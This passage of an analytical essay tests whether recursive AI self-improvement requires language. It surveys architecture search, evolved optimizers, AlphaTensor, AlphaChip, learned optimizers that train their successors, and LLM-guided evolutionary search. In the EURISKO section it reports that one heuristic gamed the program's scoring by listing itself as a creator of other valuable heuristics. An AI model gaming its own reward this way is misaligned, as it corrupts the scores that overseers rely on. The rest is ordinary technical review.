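Jilk's faculty combines concepts with language, but in people the two can be separate. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) presents the best case that they are. Brain imaging shows a network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that is active when people understand or produce language in any form. The same areas are largely inactive when people do mathematics, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

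Evidence from brain damage supports this. Some people with severe aphasia, whose brain damage has left them unable to use words or grammar properly, can still solve mathematical problems, plan, and reason about causes. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome can have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. Some deaf children grow up for years with little or no language because nobody around them signs. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

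The finding about computer code is the most relevant to self-improving AI, since much of improving AI is programming. If people can understand a program without using their language areas, a machine might not need language to understand one either. But those people presumably learned to program through language, from lessons and books.

Lupyan and colleagues argue most convincingly for language's role in learning. Deaf children who have had no conventional sign language struggle to understand what other people believe, but adults who lose language to aphasia mostly keep this ability. Language may therefore be important for developing this ability but not for using it later. Language also gives people number words, which very few could invent but almost anyone can learn. People without number words struggle with exact quantities even in a society that uses numbers. A vocabulary contains thousands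 of abstractions like these, which earlier speakers worked out and later speakers learn with little effort.

Lupyan and colleagues also dispute the evidence from adults. Some people with aphasia do worse on reasoning tasks that involve no words, or have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Interfering with language in healthy people makes it harder for them to learn rules. They add that language and thinking may use separate brain areas as a result of practice, so the separation does not show that thinking developed independently of language.

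Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the separation is already present in young children. They also point out that language areas lie close to areas used for reasoning, so one injury can damage both. A patient who loses both abilities may therefore just have a larger injury, but one who loses language and still reasons well shows that an adult can do that reasoning without language. This gives Fedorenko and colleagues the better case about adults. Their evidence is weaker on whether people could acquire the same abstractions without language, since most of the adults they describe had used language for years. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further than Lupyan and colleagues and argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them.

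The evidence from aphasia counts against the strong reading of Jilk's claim, that any sustained self-improvement needs language. It is little evidence against the weak reading, which is only about using human knowledge quickly. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves call language "a powerful tool for the transmission of cultural knowledge".

Lupyan and colleagues propose testing machines more directly by training some networks on language and others only on non-linguistic data, then comparing them on tasks that use no words. They predict that the networks without language would manage what animals can do but struggle with analogies and with learning a wide range of skills. Experiments that remove the names from optimization tasks address a narrower version of this question.

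### How far the models meet the description

| Requirement | Judgement | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way links between words and perception | Partly met | Whether content learned mostly from text counts as grounded, and how much weak vision matters |
| Graded activation that depends on context | Met in the cases researchers have examined | Little, although the method shows only part of the computation |
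| Mental simulation | Partly met, and better in text than for physical scenes | Whether models picture a scene internally at all |
| Language applied to physical action | Not yet shown by these tests | Whether acting through code or through people is enough |

Language models have more of the linguistic side of the faculty than the perceptual side, so their success at improving AI fits Jilk's claim only loosely. Their perceptual weaknesses, however, make part of the claim testable. If agents that miscount objects in pictures can keep improving AI software, that work does not require accurate vision, and Jilk's description of the faculty includes more than is necessary. He could still be right about hardware, where progress depends on materials and machines that someone has to see and handle.

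## What AutoML and evolutionary search achieved without language

An optimizer with no words or concepts tests Jilk's claim more directly than a language model with weak visual perception. Researchers built many such optimizers between 2016 and 2023. Several improved the architecture behind today's language models, the algorithms that train networks, or the arithmetic and chips used in training.

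### How an architecture search works

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the design of networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The search had five steps:

1. People defined the search space. Each layer of such a network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. The program could choose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 and use 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That gives 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ designs for a network of 15 layers, before counting the possible connections between layers.
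2. A small network called the controller proposed a design, one choice at a time. It had two layers of 35 units each and had never been trained on text.
3. The program built the proposed network and trained it from scratch, going through 45,000 images 50 times.
4. It scored the trained network on 5,000 other images.
5. It updated the controller to make the choices behind good scores more likely, then returned to the second step.

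The update in the last step follows this rule:

change in controller ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(design)

Here R is the score, b is a running average of recent scores, and P is the probability the controller gave the design. Designs that score above this average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Zoph and Le used the cube of the accuracy as the score, which widens the gaps between good networks. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy, for example, raises the score from 0.73 to 0.86.

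The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). It took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) and 28 days according to the survey *AutoML* (2019), so it used either about 11,000 or about 22,000 GPU-days. The search alone produced a network that misclassified 4.47% of the test images, and Zoph and Le lowered this to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. The closest comparable human design misclassified 3.74%, and a human design that used a further trick misclassified 3.46%.

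Their second search produced a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that processes text one word at a time. The score was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The new cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best network. It also outperformed the LSTM, the standard recurrent cell of the time. The controller was itself an LSTM, so putting the new cell into it and searching again would have been one turn of a recursive loop, but the controller stayed an LSTM in all the experiments.

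### When random choice does nearly as well

Zoph and Le's controller beat random search on the text task. Later methods did worse in such comparisons. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two baselines. Random sampling draws one design from the search space and keeps it, while random search draws many, scores them and keeps the best.

By 2019 researchers had greatly reduced the computing needed for architecture search through weight sharing, in which all candidate designs use one common set of weights. The program can then score a design without training it from scratch. The developers of two leading weight-sharing methods, ENAS and DARTS, had compared them on the text task with random searches of one and eight designs, respectively. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random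 search as much computing as DARTS, two GPU-days, which was enough to try more than 300 designs.

Random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published results of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS figure. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, the best result of any automated method, but a repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5. Differences this small are therefore weak evidence of which method is better. A hand-designed network had already reached 54.4.

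Random sampling is an easier baseline to beat, and many methods barely beat it. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. They compared the designs each method found with random designs from the same search space, training both the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random designs were more accurate on average. The largest gain from searching was 2.87%.

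Yang and colleagues also showed why. People had already built most of the useful knowledge into the network's overall layout, which they fixed before the search began. The team trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS searches, and every one classified between 96.18% and 97.56% of the images correctly. Replacing the building blocks with deliberately poor ones changed average accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while changing the training recipe changed it by more than three.

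This is a good reason to credit those results mostly to the designers rather than the search. But it is weak evidence that a search without language cannot discover much, because these spaces contained so little to discover. A fairer test requires a search space where most designs are bad and a few are much better than existing ones.

### Two searches that improved the Transformer

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and current language models descend from it. Its main component, attention, compares each word with others to determine which are relevant to it. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search to look for a better version in a space of about 10¹¹⁵ possible designs.

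The program kept a population of 100 designs. In each round it drew 30 at random, copied the best of them with a few random changes, and trained and scored the copy. It then drew another 30 and removed the worst. Designs that scored poorly after a short training run got no more training, and more than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first such check.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that the search took 6.8 days on 200 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. An earlier outside estimate of the emissions was 88 times too high because it assumed the search trained full-size models.

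The starting population made a large difference. In trials on English-to-German translation, the ordinary Transformer had a perplexity of 4.75. Searches that began with copies of the Transformer found designs that averaged 4.50. Searches that began with random designs used similar compute but averaged 5.23, which is worse than the human-designed Transformer.

The Evolved Transformer's advantage also shrank as models grew. With 7 million weights, it scored 0.7 points higher than the Transformer on BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they match human ones. With more than 200 million weights, the difference was 0.2 points.

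Google still used the design in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the largest Evolved Transformer reached a perplexity of 10.2 and the largest ordinary one 10.7 after the same number of training steps. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* estimates that using the design in Meena saved about 15 times the emissions of the search. The saving benefited the chatbot but did not improve the search.

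Two years later, a Google team tried again with much smaller building blocks. In *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), they searched over programs made of operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could construct it from them. The search space was broad, and 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer broke down within five minutes of training. The team again had to start the population with copies of the Transformer.

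The search tried about 25,000 programs at an average of 1.1 TPU-hours each. That comes to roughly 1,150 TPU-days, slightly less than the Evolved Transformer's 1,360. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. One concerned the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The search squared its output:

f(x) = max(0, x)²

An input of 3 now gives 9, and an input of −3 still gives 0. The other change added a small filter inside the attention component. This filter mixes each word's numbers with those of the two words before it.

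With 537 million weights, Primer matched T5, an older Google model that needed 4.2 times as much computing. To match a Transformer that already included later human improvements, Primer needed half the computing. With 1.9 billion weights, it matched a model similar to a small GPT-3 using a third of the computing. The 4.2 figure would have been larger if T5 had trained for longer. David So and his colleagues acknowledge that researchers could inflate such a figure this way, so they used T5's published training schedule. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) gives the Evolved Transformer's speedup over the original Transformer as about 1.3.

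People also had to work out what the search had found. The winning program multiplied some internal values by −1.12, which made no difference, and shared some weights in a way that generally hurt. After testing the changes separately, So and colleagues recommended the two that helped most reliably. A program could also run such tests, but here people turned a long list of odd instructions into two ideas that other engineers could use.

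Engineers did use one of them, the squared ReLU. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) compared language models of about 1.3 billion weights and found that squaring the ReLU raised the average score on eight tests from 48.85% to 50.48%. Nvidia used the squared function in Nemotron-H, according to *BitSparse* (2026), and in Nemotron-3, according to *Training nGPT* (2026). So a search that used no language produced a component of language models that people still train.

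### Learning algorithms from basic operations

These searches changed the architecture but not the training method. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an attempt to evolve the whole learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations. The search began with empty programs and, on simple artificial data, produced neural networks trained by gradient descent.

Other experiments started from an existing algorithm and let evolution adapt it to a task. When the task required protection against memorising the training examples, evolution produced operations resembling dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. When the task required fast learning, evolution produced a learning rate that fell over time. People had already invented all of these methods.

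This result is some evidence against Jilk's premise that a system without language would take far too long to rediscover human knowledge. Blind variation found versions of gradient descent and dropout, which are important pieces of that knowledge. But people chose the operations and the scores, and So and colleagues describe searches of this kind as confined to "miniature tasks". Each trial also took little compute, so the evidence fits the weak reading of Jilk's claim.

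Program search had a more practical success with Lion, an optimizer (here, the rule that changes a network's weights during training). *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), by researchers at Google and UCLA, reports how an evolutionary search found it. At each step, Lion calculates:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The first line blends the gradient g with m, a running average of past gradients. The second line changes the weight w using only the sign of the blend, +1 or −1. The learning rate is η, and λ pulls the weight slightly towards zero. The last line updates m. The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how much past gradients count.

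Apart from that pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, whether its blend is 0.002 or 2. Adam, the usual optimizer when Lion appeared, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to give each weight its own step size. Lion doesn't keep this second average, so it needs less memory. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) repeats an explanation from Lion's developers that taking only the sign adds noise, which can help a network do well on data it was not trained on.

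Lion cut the computing needed to train image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. On language models it performed about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Its advantage grew with the number of examples processed at each step, but in some settings the improvement was small or statistically insignificant. Google used Lion to train the model that predicts whether people will click on search advertisements. But Lion did not make Adam obsolete. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt jump between +1 and −1 can stop some models from settling on a solution, and that researchers have proposed a smoother version.

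Recent work of this kind is more modest. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates, combined with parts of Adam. The search scored candidates on training runs of only 500 steps, so some of the resulting settings may suit only short runs, according to the paper.

The paper reasonably presents the agreement with Lion as independent evidence that sign-based updates work. The agreement also shows that a search without language can't learn from published work on its own. Lion's update rule had been public for more than two years, and anyone who could read could have started from it. The evolutionary program couldn't read about it, so it used its trials to find a similar rule. Its designers could have given it Lion's rule, but the knowledge would still have come from people who read.

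### Faster arithmetic and chip layouts

Reinforcement learning without language has also helped improve the infrastructure that AI runs on. Training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice gives the product of two 4×4 matrices in 49 multiplications.

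In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which treats the search for such methods as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that represents the task. Each move stands for one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the board. The player wins by reducing every entry to zero, and a shorter game means a faster method.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that arithmetic in 50 years. When rewarded instead for speed on a particular chip, it found methods that multiplied large matrices on that chip 10% to 20% faster than the usual ones. Since AlphaTensor is itself a neural network, faster multiplication could in principle speed up its own training, but the published experiments did not use the new methods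 for that.

The discovery did help another search. For 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor had found a method with 96 multiplications. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started a different search program from that method and found one with 95. Neither program used language, but the method passed from one to the other through two people who had read about it.

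AlphaChip comes closer to a loop between AI and its hardware. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in 2021. It places the large components of a chip one at a time and is scored on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. It first trains on earlier chip designs, so experience with one chip can improve the layout of the next. Google says it has used AlphaChip for a growing share of the layout in every generation since then of TPUs, the chips that train its AI models.

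Other chip researchers doubt that the method is better than older ones. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of it and found that commercial software and simulated annealing generally produced better layouts. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs.

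Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google in 2024 that the test had left out the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped before training had finished, and relied on outdated chip technology. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and kept it, with an addendum.

The first objection matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a version without that training cannot carry anything over from one chip to the next. The critics' test is therefore weak evidence about whether AlphaChip gets better with experience. Google's evidence is hard to check because its TPU designs are private. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip handles one stage of a long design process.

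### Why one discovery rarely improved the next search

The Evolved Transformer and Primer are the best place to look for accumulation, because some of the same people ran both searches at the same company. Yet the second search started from the 2017 Transformer rather than from the first search's result. It did reuse the system of hurdles for dropping weak candidates early, which people had devised. Only the researchers carried lessons from one search to the next, so the search program could not have passed the tests that Luo and colleagues set.

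People also chose the scores, and the choice affected what the searches could find. Both of Primer's main changes slow each training step, so a search that rewarded fast steps would have rejected them. Instead, So and colleagues gave every candidate the same amount of computing and scored the quality it reached. The changes won because they greatly reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given quality.

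In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) offer a general account of such limits that distinguishes searching within a space from changing it. They call the difficulty of inventing new building blocks the "vocabulary gap". In Zoph and Le's image search, for example, people had fixed the ReLU as the function in every layer, so no amount of computing could have led the search to the squared ReLU.

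They also define when a new building block is worth having. Take a family of tasks and a fixed search budget. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that the search can find within the budget, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length once the new block π is available, and L(π) the length of the block's own definition. The block must meet two conditions:

1. L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), so the block saves more than it costs across the whole family.
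2. For some tasks, L(f) is infinite and L′(f) is not, so the block brings them within reach.

Suppose that attention takes 30 instructions to write and that five designs each use it once. Writing it out every time takes 150 instructions, while defining it once and calling it by name takes 35. The saving in search is much larger, because a random change has to hit on one correct instruction instead of 30 in a row. Hall argued that self-improving programs stall because each success makes the next search bigger, but a good new building block makes it smaller again.

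Primer had a limited ability of this kind, since its programs could define smaller programs and call them. But So and colleagues had divided the Transformer into those smaller programs themselves, such as one for attention and one for the ReLU. They called this "conceptual initialization", and the concepts came from people, much as Jilk would expect.

A search with a limited budget can't reach a design that takes 30 lucky changes in a row, even if its programming language can express that design. This is why Cao and Yang include the budget in their definition. Without a budget, the fixed vocabulary of a general programming language would rule nothing out, because such a language can express every possible computation.

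Cao and Yang's own paper contains a partial counterexample to the idea that only people can extend the vocabulary. DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs, adds fragments that recur in its solutions to a library, which it then uses to solve later problems. One round of search therefore improves the next, without relying on a model trained on human language. They reply that DreamCoder works only in narrow domains, on tasks and with scores that people supply. That limits how far it can go, but DreamCoder still shows that a program can build up a vocabulary without human words.

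The vocabulary gap applies to language models too. Cao and Yang put FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write the candidates, on the same level as other searches with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed score. They argue that a language model inherits its concepts from its training text. They say that if a model had never been trained on mathematics and was shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, no current system would form the concept of number and keep it for later use, but they report no experiment.

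If they are right, language gives a search a much larger starting vocabulary and a way to add to it, but the search is still limited by that vocabulary. A language model can pick up the squared ReLU from a description, whereas Zoph and Le's controller would have needed a programmer to add it to the list of options.

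## Learning algorithms that improve themselves without language

A learning algorithm that trained its own replacement would be stronger evidence against Jilk's claim than any architecture search, because each gain could make the next one easier to find. Researchers have been trying to build one for more than forty years. Each attempt should be judged by whether the improved learner made the next improvement, and for how long it kept doing so.

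### EURISKO

Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as generalising a concept that had too few examples. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how EURISKO stored its heuristics as objects in the programming language Lisp, so it could generate, modify and test them. A heuristic that was good at changing heuristics could then change the others, which made the design recursive in a way that the stack of learning-rate tuners was not.

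But EURISKO relied on a person to tell good changes from bad ones. Ren and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that the user had to interpret the output and remove heuristics that led nowhere. EURISKO also scored its own heuristics, but the scores were easy to corrupt. Lenat reported that one heuristic raised its score by adding its name to the list of creators of other valuable heuristics. In 1981 he won a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with a fleet designed with EURISKO, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Because he kept intervening, nobody can tell how long EURISKO would have kept improving alone.

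In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a further reason for the difficulty. The earlier program AM had done well because Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed much more code, and similar changes to them usually produced nonsense. Lenat therefore divided each of EURISKO's heuristics into many small labelled parts, which made small changes useful again. EURISKO could improve its rules partly because a person had found a good way to write them down.

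Those word-like labels were not concepts in Jilk's sense, because EURISKO had no experience of the things they stood for. If someone had consistently replaced each label with a random string, the program would have run the same way, but Lenat could no longer have read its output and weeded out the bad results. The concepts were in the user's head, which fits Jilk's view.

### Optimizers that train optimizers

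Later researchers replaced the user's judgement with an automatic score. They worked on learned optimizers, which are small neural networks that do the job of a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam. At each step of training, the learned optimizer calculates how to change every weight of the model:

new weight = old weight − U(gradient, other statistics; θ)

U is the learned optimizer and θ is its weights. An outer loop finds good values for θ by adding random noise to it, training models with the altered optimizers, and shifting θ towards the alterations that led to lower error. Usually a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam determines the size of that shift, so the top level of the system is still fixed.

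In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used Adam to train a learned optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks. They then used that optimizer, in place of Adam, to train new learned optimizers from random weights. The learned optimizer did about as well as Adam for 10,000 updates, but results worsened when training continued. The new optimizers did not train any successors, so the loop ran only once.

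The next experiment did without a hand-designed optimizer altogether. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random, and arranged the learning in three nested levels:

1. A learned optimizer trained a target model, such as a small image classifier.
2. Another learned optimizer from the same group adjusted the weights of the first one, so that it would train target models better.
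3. Population-based training chose which optimizers to keep and which of them would train the others.

Population-based training is a form of evolutionary search that runs while its candidates are still learning. About every three hours, the program picked two optimizers at random and tested both on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's weights and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with another optimizer from the group. It also had a 10% chance of changing how many steps an optimizer ran before the next update to its weights.

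The group ran for 10 days on 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, meaning that the error grew. After some days they matched Adam when it used one learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, because better optimizers were now doing the training. By the end they outperformed Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

In this experiment, the improved learner did make the next improvement. Some of the target models processed text, but the optimizers received only gradients and similar numbers, so no model trained on language proposed any of the changes. The experiment is the best evidence so far against the strong reading of Jilk's claim, which is that any sustained self-improvement needs language.

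The short paper omits several measurements needed to judge how strong its evidence is. It reports results only on the kinds of task the optimizers trained on, and they may have done worse on others. It doesn't compare them with a second group trained by Adam with the same computing power, so it doesn't show whether self-training was faster than the ordinary method. Its results end on the tenth day, after which progress might have continued to accelerate or levelled off.

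The acceleration could also have another explanation, because neural networks often learn slowly at first and then quickly, even when the optimizer that trains them never changes. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have frozen the trainers in one group halfway through and let those in another keep improving. Luo and colleagues' second comparison uses the same logic, withholding a system's gains when it revises itself. I think Metz and colleagues' explanation is more likely, because random optimizers are very poor trainers and must improve before they can train anything effectively.

 

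The result also fits the weak reading, under which self-improvement without language is possible but should be slow. The optimizers used the equivalent of thousands of years of computing to overtake Adam, which had been public since 2014 and takes only a few lines of code.

### VeLO and the attempt to scale up

Several of the same researchers then built a much larger learned optimizer, VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). They trained it for about four weeks on Google's TPU chips, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months. On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times as fast.

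Metz and colleagues also used VeLO to train a new copy of its own design from random weights, on a cluster of about 4,000 machines. The error fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO did better with an older, simpler design, which it kept improving for three days. The resulting optimizer matched tuned Adam on more than half the tasks but did not surpass it. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", and that the optimizers from the 2020 and 2021 experiments were too unreliable to train new ones on their own.

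So VeLO did not produce a better version of itself. This only weakly supports Jilk, because the problem seems to have been unstable training rather than missing knowledge of the world. In a smaller trial, averaging across four times as many tasks before each update made training much more stable. The full-scale attempt lasted 1.2 days, and the researchers say they lacked the resources to study it carefully.

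VeLO's ordinary results were also less impressive outside its own test tasks. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, left at their default settings, on four larger, standard problems. VeLO had the lowest training error on one problem, predicting molecular properties. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its training error was more than twice Adam's, although VeLO did best on images held back for testing.

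Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. Users must specify the number of training steps in advance. On one problem, VeLO reached the target training error in time only when the researchers specified 25% fewer steps than the training would actually take, and on another only when they specified the full number. Four problems are a small sample, but they test general ability more fairly than tasks that resemble VeLO's training.

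### Cheaper optimizers with more human design

Newer learned optimizers are trained on tiny problems with very little compute. The optimizer in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) was trained in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using four sets of images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method called ELO and applied it to the Celo2 design. ELO often restarts from a late point in an earlier run to give the optimizer more practice where long runs tend to fail. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) introduced a network that decides how to blend recent and older gradients.

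The table shows how far each optimizer generalized beyond its training. AdamW is a common variant of Adam, and Muon is a newer hand-designed optimizer.

| Optimizer | Training | Larger models | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months; runs of up to 200,000 steps | Fell behind above about 500 million weights | Got worse near and beyond 200,000 steps |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours; runs of up to 2,000 steps | Stable and ahead of AdamW at 1.3 billion weights | Ahead of AdamW over 50,000 steps |
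| Celo2 trained with ELO | Under 7 GPU-hours; the same four image sets | Ahead of Muon at 124 million weights, behind it at 1.3 billion | Ahead of AdamW over 50,000 steps |
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | 0.87 GPU-hours; runs of 160 steps | Level with Adam at 110 million weights | Over 250,000 steps, ahead of Adam on one small language model and about level on another |

The tie at 110 million weights may mean little, because perhaps neither optimizer trained the model well. Both ended with a loss, or error, of 7.41, while a much smaller model of the same family reached about 3.5. Adam also ran at a constant learning rate, although engineers normally lower it during training.

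Celo2 needed several hundred thousand times fewer chip-hours than VeLO, yet it stayed stable on larger models because Moudgil and colleagues built more human knowledge into it. They fixed the overall size of each update with a formula and borrowed a step from Muon that balances the directions in which the weights move. They also left the learning rate for users to choose and used AdamW to update some of the weights. Celo2 therefore does a narrower job than VeLO, which sets its own step sizes. Even so, knowledge from published research seems to have replaced a large amount of search, as the weak reading of Jilk's claim predicts.

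None of these newer optimizers trained its successor. In Huang and colleagues' method, AdamW trains the learned optimizer, first to imitate AdamW or Muon and then to outperform them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than the best hand-designed ones. Since 2021, research has made learned optimizers more stable and less compute-intensive, but it has moved away from the closed loop of that experiment.

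### DiscoRL

Reinforcement learning also depends on rules that people normally write as equations. Such a rule tells an agent how to change after it has acted and received a reward. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL learns the rule itself, and David Silver was among the researchers who built it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe the process:

1. A neural network called the meta-network starts with random weights. From an agent's predictions and rewards, it works out what the agent should change.
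2. Many agents learn by this shared rule, each in its own environment.
3. The program estimates how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusts it in the direction that helps.

In most methods, people decide what an agent should predict, such as the reward an action will bring. DiscoRL's agents make additional predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines what they come to represent. Some came to predict large rewards, and others came to predict how varied the agent's future choices would be. This is a modest counterexample to the idea that new building blocks must come from human vocabulary, although people still designed the network and the outputs for the extra predictions.

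The researchers produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train agents on two other collections of games. They produced a second rule, Disco103, from the Atari games and those two collections. They then tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Performance improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

In the *Nature* article, Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari games, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. That was higher than any human-designed rule in the comparison, including the one used by DeepMind's MuZero. Disco57 was learned from those same games, so the results elsewhere are better evidence of a general advance. It also beat MuZero on ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third in a NetHack competition. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Disco103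 came close to MuZero but did not beat it.

DiscoRL shows that a machine without language can find a learning algorithm better than those designed by experts, at least in games. It is less recursive than the 2021 experiment. There was some feedback, because a better rule produced better agents, whose experience helped to improve the rule. But the procedure that adjusted the meta-network never changed, and Oh and colleagues do not report using the discovered rule to discover another.

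### Removing the outer optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to remove that fixed procedure. In their system, a neural network changes all its own weights as it runs, including those that determine how it makes later changes.

One obstacle to a network changing its own weights is that it has far more weights than outputs. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights but produces only 100 numbers at a time. To solve this, the network produces two lists of 100 numbers and multiplies every entry in one by every entry in the other, which gives 10,000 products, one for each weight. The network also produces its own learning rates, which control how much of each change takes effect.

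Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system starts with a neural network that has random weights and changes them itself. The system stores the resulting versions of the network, and the more reward a version earns, the more often the system runs it. They call this method fitness monotonic execution. People designed the rule for choosing which version to run, but the network makes every change to its weights.

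They first tested it on a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward. The network found the right lever after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. A simple method that added random noise to the weights and kept the best result did equally well, so this test provided no evidence that self-modification helped.

The second test, CartPole, requires a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. The self-modifying network improved faster than the version with random noise, and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. This suggests that selection had favoured networks that were good at changing themselves, as well as ones good at balancing. If so, the improved learner did make further improvements, but only on a toy problem and for a short time, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their experiments "minimalistic".

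They also leave open whether their selection rule is itself a simple outer optimizer. If it is, so is natural selection, which follows a fixed rule and still produced organisms that were better at adapting. A fixed selection rule therefore need not prevent a system from getting better at improving itself. This work does not test whether a self-modifying network could keep doing so on a hard problem with an amount of compute like VeLO's.

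## Language models as the source of variation in evolutionary search

Published methods such as Lion appear in the text that recent language models train on, so a search can draw on them if a language model writes its new candidates. One round of such a search goes as follows:

1. The program picks one or more parents from an archive of earlier candidates, usually favouring high scores.
2. It puts the parents' code into a prompt, often with their scores and a description of the task, and asks a language model for a better version.
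3. It runs the new code.
4. An evaluator scores the result.
5. If the score is good enough, the program adds the new code to the archive.

The main difference from the search that produced the Evolved Transformer is in the second step, where a language model replaces random changes with its own. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) points out that this takes far more computing. Random changes take almost none, so a conventional search can run through millions of candidates. Current systems that use a model often keep only dozens or a few hundred, so the model's changes have to be much better than random ones.

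### The same formula, changed in two ways

Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMO-SR*, describe a system that searches for equations that fit data. One task concerns a damped oscillator, which behaves somewhat like a weight on a spring that friction slows down. The system has to find a formula for the acceleration from the position x and the velocity v. At one point the candidate was

acceleration = c₀x

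where c₀ is a constant that a separate program fits to the data. A random subtree mutation picks any part of the formula and puts a randomly generated piece in its place. Replacing x in this way might give c₀ sin(x²), or c₀(v − v), which is always zero. The language model instead returned

acceleration = c₀x + c₁v

The prompt had described x and v as the position and velocity of a damped oscillator, and the model explained its new term by referring to such a system. Friction depends on velocity, so adding the term was a sensible step that random mutation would take only by luck. The term wasn't quite right, because the equation that generated the data contains v³ and xv but no term in v alone.

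Rossetti and colleagues then replaced the model's edits with random subtree mutations, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They also tested a version that alternated between the two. Over five runs on each of two oscillator datasets, the version that used only the model's edits was the most accurate, even though the model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small.

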